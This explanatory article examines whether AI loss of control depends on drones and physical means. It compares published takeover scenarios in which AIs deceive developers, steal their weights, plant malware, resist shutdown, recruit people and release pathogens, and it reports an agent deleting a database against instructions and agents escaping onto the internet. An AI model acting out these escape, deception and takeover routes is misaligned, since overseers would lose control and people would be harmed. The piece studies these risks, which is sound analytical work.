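# Autonomous Weapons and Existential Risk: Does Losing Control of AI Depend on Drones and Physical Action?

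## What autonomous weapons and loss of control are

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. The two subjects developed separately. Diplomats, lawyers and military officials have argued about autonomous weapons for well over a decade, mostly over civilian casualties and the laws of war. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep capable AI systems from doing harm, worry more about general-purpose systems that write, program and plan. The subjects overlap in the concern that an AI system beyond human control might use weapons or other machines to disempower or kill people. The Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, notes in its entry on autonomous weapons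 that some people consider them a potential existential risk.

### Degrees of human involvement

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and engage targets without further input from an operator, according to the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and adds that the user cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, because it strikes when readings from its surroundings match a general target profile.

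The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a United Nations weapons conference ended in November 2026 without opening treaty negotiations. The American categories are still useful because they sort weapons by what the human operator does rather than by how advanced the technology is.

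At one end, a person approves each attack. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop", and the directive calls such weapons semi-autonomous. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to a target that a person has picked.

With a human "on the loop", the weapon picks its targets while an operator watches and can halt it. These supervised weapons typically defend a ship or base against a barrage of missiles, which may arrive too fast, or too many at once, for anyone to approve each shot. An older version of the Department of Defense directive permitted them for this job if they did not select humans as targets. The 2023 definition counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they attack unless the operator stops them.

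When a human is "out of the loop", no person chooses the particular target. In the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters by itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says the Harpy arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon.

Even then, a person decides to launch the weapon. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a commander can satisfy this by assessing the area and choosing to deploy a weapon that then operates alone. The human decision comes earlier and covers more targets, such as any radar transmitter in the area instead of one particular transmitter.

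The same machine can move between categories. The American company Anduril makes a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril markets it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still approve each attack. Autonomy therefore depends on policy as well as engineering, according to Just Security. This is a concern for loss of control because a rule about how to use a weapon restrains only those who follow it.

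A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, that a person, software or both may steer. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so no person has to steer each one. An armed drone is not an autonomous weapon if a person pilots it remotely. A weapon can also be autonomous without being a drone, as some missile defence systems on ships are.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. It does not clearly cover AI software that helps commanders plan attacks, although such software may shape an attack more than the missile does. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole process from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year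 after that.

### Two meanings of loss of control

Military engineers and AI safety researchers both talk about losing control, but they usually have different failures in mind.

Engineers use "loss of control" to mean that a weapon or control system does something unintended and nobody can stop it in time. The Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* lists causes such as human error, malfunctions, degraded communications, faulty code and enemy cyberattacks. None of these requires the machine to have aims of its own. The remedies come from safety engineering. For example, the 2023 version of the directive requires a weapon that cannot operate as its commanders intend to break off the attack or request further input from an operator.

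AI safety researchers more often use "loss of control" to mean that a general AI agent pursues its own goals and nobody can correct it. An agent is software that plans and takes many steps towards a goal. An AI system is misaligned if its goals differ from those its developers and users intended. If misaligned systems gained decisive power over humanity through their own actions, that would be a takeover, the most extreme form of losing control.

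Official definitions leave room for much milder events. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compares two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability "to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, is stricter and requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In one case, a coding agent deleted a company's live database after being told to change nothing. This arguably met the European definition, but it did not meet the report's because people easily regained control.

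A malfunctioning weapon can cause physical destruction from the start, but its fuel, range and ammunition limit the damage, and the fault will not adapt to attempts at repair. A misaligned agent may begin with only a network connection. If capable enough, it could notice and work around attempts to stop it, and look for physical means of destruction that nobody gave it. The failures can also combine. Command and control is the set of people, software and communications through which armed forces decide and pass on orders, and a misaligned agent inside it could send working weapons against the wrong targets.

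### What control is

Most writing about loss of control never explains what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, ones "that are not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. Someone who wins the lottery honestly has not controlled the draw either, because nobody can win it reliably.

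Control in this sense concerns getting what one wants and only indirectly concerns command over other things. The paper's illustration is a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and so stays hungry. To be in control, a person or group must meet four requirements:

- They must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls "requisite variety".
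- The parts of their organisation must pull in compatible directions.

AI can damage any of these. Chin and colleagues count autonomous weapons that kill combatants as an attack on goal-setting, because people who have been killed can no longer set goals. A court that has to sort through large amounts of AI-generated fake evidence loses capacity. The court example illustrates one of the paper's main claims, that people can lose some control without any AI system gaining it.

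This definition's weakness is its breadth. Its proponents accept that loss of control has existed for a long time, and it covers cases like a swamped court, which is much less serious than a takeover. But it separates losing control of an AI system from losing control of human affairs, which discussions of AI often merge. An AI system that nobody can switch off threatens humanity only to the extent that it can stop people from getting what they need. How it might do that, and with what equipment, is a separate question from how it escaped.

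### Grades of severity

Stix and colleagues sort loss of control into three grades by the harm it causes, leaving aside the nature of control. To set the grades, they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic cost. They used cost as a proxy for severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

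| Grade | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Limited harm that people can contain easily, costing less than about $1.4 billion | An AI agent makes a purchase without asking its user |
| Bounded loss of control | Great harm that people can contain with difficulty, perhaps at great cost | An AI system escalates a military conflict until both sides bomb each other |
| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, which nobody can ever reverse | Human extinction |

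The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion; the Playbook adjusts this for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, for which the literature offered no price. The scale runs from 0 to 100 and is logarithmic:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

A cost of $1.4 billion therefore scores 62, and $550 trillion scores 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. Since no scenario fell below the lower boundary, Stix and colleagues use the term "loss of control" only for the Bounded and Strict grades.

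Eight of the scenarios were Bounded and four were Strict, and all four Strict ones ended in extinction. Of the eight Bounded scenarios, two ended in the disruption of critical infrastructure (such as electricity, water, fuel and communications), two in engineered pandemics, and only one in large-scale war. That is weak evidence about weapons, because the scenarios were classified only by how they ended. The events leading to those endings were too tangled to classify, so weapons may have played a part in other scenarios.

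The scale has a more basic weakness. For lack of better data, the Playbook uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so each scenario's two scores are identical. The graph therefore cannot show the difference between a terrible but short disaster and a less violent one that never ends, a distinction central to the idea of existential risk.

### Catastrophe, extinction and disempowerment

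A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does enormous harm, such as killing millions of people, but from which humanity could recover. An existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its power over its future. The distinction depends more on permanence than on the number of deaths. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of the world's roughly eight billion people, about 80 million would survive, and if their descendants eventually rebuilt, the disaster would have been catastrophic but not existential.

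Permanent disempowerment might involve few deaths or none. People would go on living but could never again decide what happens to them. The Playbook leaves this outcome out because it is so uncertain, even though the Playbook's own upper boundary is the point at which humanity loses control over its future. Bales (2024), as Chin and colleagues summarise the work, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. In domination, AI systems actively exercise power over people. In incapacitation, they undermine people's ability to get what they want. In disenfranchisement, they play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how the economy, culture and the state could slowly stop serving human preferences, which could end in an existential outcome without any AI system seizing power.

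Mass killing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an existential outcome. Even if drones could not kill everyone, permanent disempowerment would still be possible.

### Two questions about physical means

These distinctions raise two questions. The first is whether AI safety work has given too little weight to weapons and other physical dangers compared with purely digital ones. The answer depends partly on the second, which is whether loss of control requires physical means at all. Physical means are anything that turns an AI system's decisions into physical effects, including robots, weapons, industrial machinery and people who follow its instructions.

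An AI system might need physical means to act in the world, to keep running without people, or to kill on a large scale. To keep running without people, it would need a self-sustaining robot economy, meaning machines that can supply power, repair themselves and build their successors.

An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose an AI agent schedules the pumps and pays the contractors of a regional water company. It copies itself to servers elsewhere, and nobody can find all the copies or shut them down. The company has lost control of the agent, although nobody has been hurt. The agent can act without robots of its own, because it can change pump settings over the network and send contractors work orders that look genuine. It would have more trouble lasting without people, because its servers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and if the people who provide these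 disappeared, it would sooner or later stop running. It also lacks the means to kill on a global scale, since even poisoning the region's water would leave nearly all of humanity alive.

If the agent had a thousand armed drones, it could kill more people in the region and might frighten technicians into staying at their posts. But the drones could not make spare parts for servers or do the technicians' work, and most of the world's population would be far out of their range.

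## What published takeover scenarios rely on

Several AI researchers have written detailed stories in which misaligned AI systems take over the world. Describing every step requires them to decide when the robots and weapons arrive, so their plots show what physical means they think a takeover would need. The stories are not evidence that a takeover would happen this way.

Not all of the five scenarios compared here are meant as predictions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict accurately and has two alternative endings. The AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer calls his story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025) his worst nightmare and says it is not a prediction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an AI called Sable. They present only the story's ending as a forecast, according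 to SuperSummary's study guide to the book. The other two scenarios are the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) and Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which is a more abstract sketch.

These five scenarios are not independent. The *AI 2027* team helped shape the 2026 scenario, and Clymer thanks two of its members for conversations that inspired his story. Where the plots agree, it may be just because the writers talked to each other.

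For each scenario, the point of no return is the last moment at which people could still have stopped or reversed what was happening.

### Control lost through software and trust

In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs in autumn 2027 that its system Agent-4 is working against it. A Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending that follows, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. By December 2027, members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders are talking to it. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still unplug it, so it waits. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that December was probably the last month in which humans could plausibly have kept control.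 Agent-5 has no robots or weapons of its own at this stage.

In the race ending of "AI 2027", an American AI called Agent-5 convinces US commanders in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AIs tell leaders in Beijing the same about the United States. The commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Both countries open special economic zones, where displaced workers build factories on instructions from phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. In 2029, both sides have swarms of insect-sized armed drones. The two countries then make peace and replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly inherits the goals of both. By mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds that people are an obstacle and kills most of them with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors,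 such as people in bunkers and sailors on submarines.

Two and a half years therefore pass between the loss of control and the killing, while the number of robots grows. According to the short summary on the *AI 2027* website, the AI releases the biological weapon once it has enough robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that many routes to takeover involve new physical infrastructure, which people would first build under AI direction and robots would later build alone. Construction follows that sequence in *AI 2027*, but it starts after humans have lost their chance to intervene.

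Clymer puts the loss of control even earlier. His AI, U3, plants malware throughout the data centres of OpenEye, the company it belongs to, and falsifies experiments that might expose its real goals. It also gives a copy of itself to an Israeli informant. Within months, copies are running in Israeli, Chinese and Russian data centres. Another copy slips onto the internet, where it earns money through remote jobs, trading and scams, and acquires the equivalent of 10,000 advanced AI chips. Clymer writes that by this point, in early 2026, humanity "has already lost". U3 has no army at that point, and in August 2026 people still outnumber robots by a million to one.

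His own plot gives reasons to doubt that date. U3 estimates that OpenEye would need nearly six months to clean up the malware, and that expanding further would be difficult if the company realised U3 had betrayed it. OpenEye would be in serious trouble, but it could recover. To win, U3 still has to do a great deal in the physical world:

- It founds biotech companies whose human employees follow orders through earbuds, believing that they are looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease.
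- It plants false intelligence in Washington and Beijing, then starts a war by giving an American warship a forged order to fire.
- It releases engineered pathogens at 20 airports.
- It recruits criminals and cult members, whom it has protected from the pathogens, to work at hidden bases.

Drones appear only after this, when the remaining armed forces attack the bases. Some drones crash into reconnaissance planes, and U3's supply of missiles, drones and armed robots grows while its enemies run out of equipment. By January 2027, only 3 per cent of humanity is alive. U3 lets the survivors live under glass domes, and by 2031 it has enough robots to do without human workers. The dates are slightly inconsistent, because the pandemic supposedly begins two weeks after the war, but the war begins in July 2026 and the pandemic in June. In Clymer's account, the release of the pathogens is a better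 candidate for the point of no return than the hacking.

### A disease that makes people dependent

Sable also begins with theft and deception. Its developer, Galvanic, releases it to corporate customers without realising that Sable has manipulated its own training. According to SuperSummary, Sable steals its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips.

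For the next few months Sable works mostly through people. It befriends lonely users, takes freelance jobs using AI-generated video, bribes researchers and supplies criminals with sophisticated tools. It also uses a human intermediary to place some advanced robots in a remote barn. It worries most that someone else will build a rival AI, perhaps in a military laboratory it cannot reach over a network. It wants to weaken humanity, but it still depends on the power stations, factories and data centres that people run.

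Sable's solution is a contagious virus that causes cancer about a month after a mild illness. People need personalised cures, which Sable can design, so the world devotes all of its AI chips to running Sable, which can then choose whom to save. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died, and the shortage of workers has ended resistance to automation. Factories then start making humanoid robots to replace the dead. Three years after Sable first appeared, it works out how to improve itself without changing its goals, becomes far more intelligent and builds self-replicating molecular machines. Sable could use these to kill everyone, or everyone could die as a side effect of the machines heating the planet and blocking its sunlight.

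The study guide does not identify a point of no return, but the global spread of the virus fits best. If people had discovered the plot before then, they could have switched off the known copies of Sable and hunted for the rest with tolerable disruption. Once the virus had spread, switching Sable off would also have meant giving up the treatment.

### Weapons as bargaining power

The AI Futures Project changed two assumptions of *AI 2027*, so that three American companies start out almost level and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it, allies with a Chinese system called Deep-2 and, on November 5, 2027, spreads its weights across the internet. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, refuse American inspections and begin using it. As fear of war grows, many of them let it control targeting for drone swarms and cruise missiles.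 Where governments do not, it hides backdoors in their military software. It also helps terrorist groups work on biological weapons.

Even with these resources, the two AIs give themselves only a 10 per cent chance of taking over, and much of that chance depends on turning humans against each other. They have not broken into any country's nuclear command systems. They also face Elara-3, an AI with far more computing power that is loyal to its American developers. In December an Iranian drone swarm strikes an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. The United States retaliates but avoids escalating, so the AIs negotiate. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get three-quarters of outer space, and Elara-3 looks after the rest on behalf of the United States and its allies.

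In this story, humanity permanently gives up most of its possible future, though nobody takes over the Earth. People can still back out of the deal until late 2028, when most of the world's AI chips are running a new AI that secretly enforces it.

### A failure without a coup

Christiano wrote *What failure looks like* partly to counter the image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. In the first half of his account, machine learning makes society better at getting what it can measure at the expense of what people actually want, which slowly leads to catastrophe. This resembles the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues later described. In the second half, training produces systems that seek influence for its own sake, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

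Neither half of Paul Christiano's "What Failure Looks Like" gives a date for a turning point. In the second half, the turning point comes when people rely on so many automated systems that they could not recover if many failed together. The physical means of takeover are whatever society has already automated, which could include armed forces. Christiano thinks a war would make the danger worse, but he wanted to describe how things could fail without one.

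### The scenarios compared

The last column removes armed drones from each story and leaves everything else, including missiles, ordinary robots and biological weapons.

| Scenario | Point of no return | Physical means before it | Physical means after it | Does the story still work with military drones removed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | December 2027, according to its authors | Data centres, and officials who trust the AI | Human builders, robot factories, drones and other weapons; then biological weapons, with drones killing the survivors | Yes for the takeover; extinction becomes slower or less certain |
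| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable story | Global spread of the virus (inferred from the plot) | Stolen chips, hired and deceived people, laboratories, a few robots | Dependence on cures, humanoid robots, then molecular machines | Yes; drones have no role in the plot |
| Clymer | Early 2026, according to Clymer; mid-2026, judging by the plot | Hacked data centres, and by mid-2026 also laboratory staff, a war and hidden bases | Pathogens, human recruits, missiles, drones, then a robot workforce | Probably, but the AI has a harder fight |
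| AI Futures Project | No takeover; the division of space becomes permanent in late 2028 | Drone swarms and missiles under AI targeting, pathogens in preparation, allied governments | Robots and spacecraft | Probably, on worse terms for the AIs |
| Christiano | Undated; when people can no longer recover from widespread failures | Automated companies, institutions and infrastructure | The same systems, no longer serving people | Yes; the argument does not depend on any particular weapon |

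### Taking out the drones

In *AI 2027*, drones help to justify the arms race, make resistance look hopeless, and kill the last survivors.

Other parts of the plot could also alarm the military and justify the build-up. Agent-5 warns about hypersonic missiles and an AI-assisted nuclear first strike as well as drones. The build-up also has a commercial motive, since investors put trillions of dollars into the zones and most of the new manufacturing capacity goes into building more factories. People fail to resist because, by 2029, the AIs have captured the political institutions that would have to organise resistance and most people are living comfortably, rather than because they fear drones.

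Drones are harder to replace in the third job. Without them, some people in bunkers and submarines might live for months or years, and Consensus-1 would have to send ground robots after them or wait for their supplies to run out. It might never find some of them. The survivors could not take back control of the planet, but their survival would affect whether humanity went extinct.

All of this assumes that the biological weapons work. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes that in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that a disease could not spread quietly around the world if enough places used real-time genetic sequencing to look for new viruses. He also estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these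 would reduce it by a factor of 18:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

A patient who would otherwise infect ten people would then infect about 0.6 on average, and the outbreak would die out. If so, an AI that wanted to kill everyone would have to rely much more on drones, robots or other weapons.

Buterin's argument is a stronger objection to the Sable and U3 stories than to *AI 2027*. Sable and U3 release their pathogens while people still run governments and hospitals. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 waits until it has captured government and media, so it could interfere with the air filters, the sequencing or the warnings.

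U3 depends on its drones more than Consensus-1 does. When the remaining armies fire missiles at U3's bases, they appear at first to be winning. If U3 had no drones to bring down reconnaissance planes, the armies would find more of its real bases. But U3 also moves its bases, builds decoys and disables satellites. Its enemies have lost the experts who could repair their equipment, while its own factories keep producing. U3 would probably still win, as long as enough bases survived the first weeks.

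Drones matter in the 2026 scenario mainly because they let the AIs make threats before anything is settled. The data centre strike could have used missiles instead. Elara-3 accepts a poor deal because it wants to avoid death and destruction, so any comparable threat would have a similar effect. If the AIs had no weapons, not even pathogens, they would have only hacking and persuasion to use against an opponent that was improving faster than they were, and little to bargain with.

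The AIs in these plots depend far more on robots that can do human jobs than on drones or other machines that can kill. Consensus-1 does not kill people until robots can replace them, U3 needs human workers until 2031, and Sable keeps part of the workforce alive while factories build androids. One commenter on Clymer's story objected that the surviving 3 per cent could not maintain all the industry U3 would need.

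### Steps the authors leave out

Clymer nearly stopped his story at the point where humanity "has already lost". The ending seemed obvious to him because the AI in his story thought a hundred times faster than people and controlled a meaningful share of the world's AI hardware. But he found this unsatisfying and called it an appeal to a "superintelligence of the gaps". He then wrote the war, the pandemic and the hidden bases, warning that his guesses were "probably wildly off". His story therefore describes the physical step at length, but his claim about when humanity lost does not depend on it.

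Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to skip more steps. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they write that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself, and the story could have jumped from its opening straight to superintelligence. That version would need no bribed researchers, virus or androids, but it would leave open who or what carries out the first molecular experiments. In the published version, Sable already has robots and a workforce when it starts them. In *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that no digital realm exists independently of physical infrastructure. They assume that a superintelligence would find some way to get the equipment. The website's list of questions about the story describes the ending as their "actual best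 guess" at what is physically possible.

Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They still tried to describe how the AI would win, because they thought that merely asserting its victory would waste much of the project's value. But they describe the robot economy in much more detail than the biological weapons, which appear in 2030 with no account of how Consensus-1 developed them.

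In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), the policy writer Jake Steckler doubts that recent cases of AI agents escaping and hacking companies are precursors to AI overthrowing governments by military force. He quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who suggests that governments and militaries may come to depend fully on AI systems, which could then "seize hard power". Steckler thinks this would be much harder than such accounts suggest, although he considers poorly controlled military AI a serious danger. His objection is stronger against Clymer's story, where U3 has to defeat armies, than against *AI 2027*, where officials hand over power before anyone fights. A rebuttal of the *AI 2027* scenario would have to show that officials would notice the deception or refuse to give the AI so much authority.

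### What the authors have changed since

The revisions to *AI 2027* concern dates and resistance more than weapons. *AI 2027* added a note in November 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, while its median estimates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has also admitted a flaw in the other, "slowdown" ending, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. He now thinks it would probably find some way to resist, as it does in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario.

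That correction makes weapons more important. In the race ending, Agent-4 can wait years for robots because nobody is trying to stop it. An AI that faces shutdown within weeks has no time to build an economy, so it has to use existing weapons and governments. Kokotajlo finds the rapid treaty in the 2026 scenario a little too optimistic, and mentions a third world war as one alternative. The scenario's main author also thinks the deal could plausibly break down, and says he followed the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model.

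In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says he expects hacking to frighten people before bioterrorism does. Events in 2026 fit that order. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI got onto the internet without permission and hacked other companies, and that an Anthropic model manipulated people in a similar incident. These events resemble Sable's first months, when it relied on networks and people, but they do not test the later part of the story, which involves a virus and a robot workforce.

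AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how its video changed Sable, the scenario's AI, to resemble today's systems more closely. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary text and runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind. Most of the listed changes concern how Sable thinks, which suggests that the early, digital part of the plot does not need a new kind of AI.

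Christiano's argument still does not depend on any single mechanism. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that some risk would remain without almost any one of the factors he mentioned, because each made the situation only a little worse. But he has become more willing to discuss sudden takeover. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AI systems capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, and that Christiano had gone on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to warn about how fast AI was advancing.

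## How an AI without a body could act through people and machines

Some people do not worry about misaligned AI because software has no body. *Memetic Judo #2*, an essay on answering this objection, gives a typical version, in which an AI confined to the internet has few ways to affect the world and would probably not turn against people while it needed them to maintain its servers and power supply. The essay's shortest reply, from Karl von Wendt, is that if an AI could do little without a body, then a human dictator could do little either, because he cannot invade a country on his own.

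A dictator acts through people who already obey him, and he can punish those who refuse. An escaped AI would start without such a following. Whether it could manage without a body depends on how easily it could get people and machines to work for it, and by late 2026 there was some evidence on that question.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat all of humanity. By defeat he meant that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He left aside why they would want to and asked only whether they could succeed if they tried. His AIs can do anything that a person working remotely from a computer can do. The argument has five premises:

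- Whoever builds the first such AI can run hundreds of millions of copies of it.
- The copies can earn money and spend it on more computing power.
- They can recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them, so that nobody can simply switch them off.
- They can operate robots and weapons remotely, or get people to build new ones.
- They cooperate with each other against humanity.

Karnofsky also asks readers to imagine that another planet has a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled people who want to bring down our civilisation but can reach us only over the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and about a large population of disembodied AIs for the same reason.

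The comparison overstates the danger from AI in one way, because nobody on Earth could cut the power to another planet, whereas AIs run in buildings that people own and supply with electricity. It understates the danger in another way, because the people on the other planet would have to find a way into Earth's companies and governments, many of which already use AI.

### The number of copies

Training an AI takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates when AI might transform the economy. He assumed that training would take 10³⁰ arithmetical operations and that one copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could therefore run a single copy for

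10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's five billion people of working age.

Both inputs are very uncertain. Karnofsky, for example, assumed that running each copy would take a tenth of the computation in Cotra's central estimate. If each copy needed ten times as much computation and training took a tenth as much, the same calculation would give about 3 million copies. They would still outnumber the US armed forces but amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the world's workers. Karnofsky calls his figure a starting point, because the copies could buy more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

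Some readers objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left to run copies of the AI. Karnofsky replied that if a company could raise the money for a speculative project, it could probably raise as much again once the project had worked.

### Money and a safe place to run

Karnofsky suggests that the copies could make money from financial trading and inventions, and that their economy might eventually equal or outgrow humanity's. He concedes that people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run safely, do research and build equipment.

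He describes several ways the AIs could get a headquarters. Human allies could rent servers and buy land in their own names, which would make the headquarters hard for the authorities to recognise. The AIs could also stay in their developer's data centre and fake evidence that they were doing their assigned work. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

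He thinks the danger would remain even if AIs were kept scarce. He borrows an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". The tinder is the computing power that anyone can rent, which an escaped AI could use to run many more copies of itself.

Most of these plans need a period in which nobody understands what is happening. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that revolutions can also break out quickly after a long quiet period. One reader countered that people who saw the signs would start fighting too, and nearly all of them would be on the same side. That makes recruitment risky for the AI, because anyone it approaches might expose it.

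### Persuading people to help

AI systems can already be more persuasive than professionals, at least in short written conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

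One of these experiments used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They received the topics a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. They shifted opinion by 6.9 points compared with the control group, and the AIs shifted it by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, which measured behaviour, canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude by about 21 pence.

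The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while champion debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. An AI would probably lose much of this advantage on the telephone, where it could not make as many claims.

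The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. By then the AIs' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months. One persuasive conversation would not be enough for a helper who had to keep a secret for a year, but an AI could keep talking to them.

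Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that giving away part of a pound is weak evidence about larger decisions. Linch estimates that AI's general persuasive ability is between that of an average person and an average professional. But Linch also describes a covert study in which researchers in Zurich let an AI argue with people on Reddit. It changed more minds than about 98 per cent of human users, and it lied freely, for example by posing as a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks the study was unethical but more realistic for that reason, since an AI attempting a takeover would lie too.

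People in persuasion experiments have agreed to talk with the chatbot, but outside experiments they can ignore its arguments. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users listen to an argument.

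Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also finds that AI's success at persuasion in studies has not carried over to the real world. One reason he gives for caring about persuasion is recruitment, since an AI that could not yet act in the world by itself might convince people to act for it.

Averages are a poor guide to recruitment, though, because an AI would need only a few helpers. Suppose it wrote to a million people and one in 10,000 agreed to do something seriously wrong. It would have 100 helpers, which might be enough, but any of the other 999,900 people could report it. These studies do not measure how many people would agree to make a sacrifice or break the law. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as on opinions, but political action is very different from helping to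 hide an escaped AI.

### Paying people to help

Hiring someone for an ordinary job is much easier than converting them to a cause, and AI agents have begun hiring people. The company Andon Labs lets AI agents run real businesses as experiments, including a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. When the café needed a barista, according to Fortune (2026), the agent in charge advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made offers by itself. In San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time shop workers.

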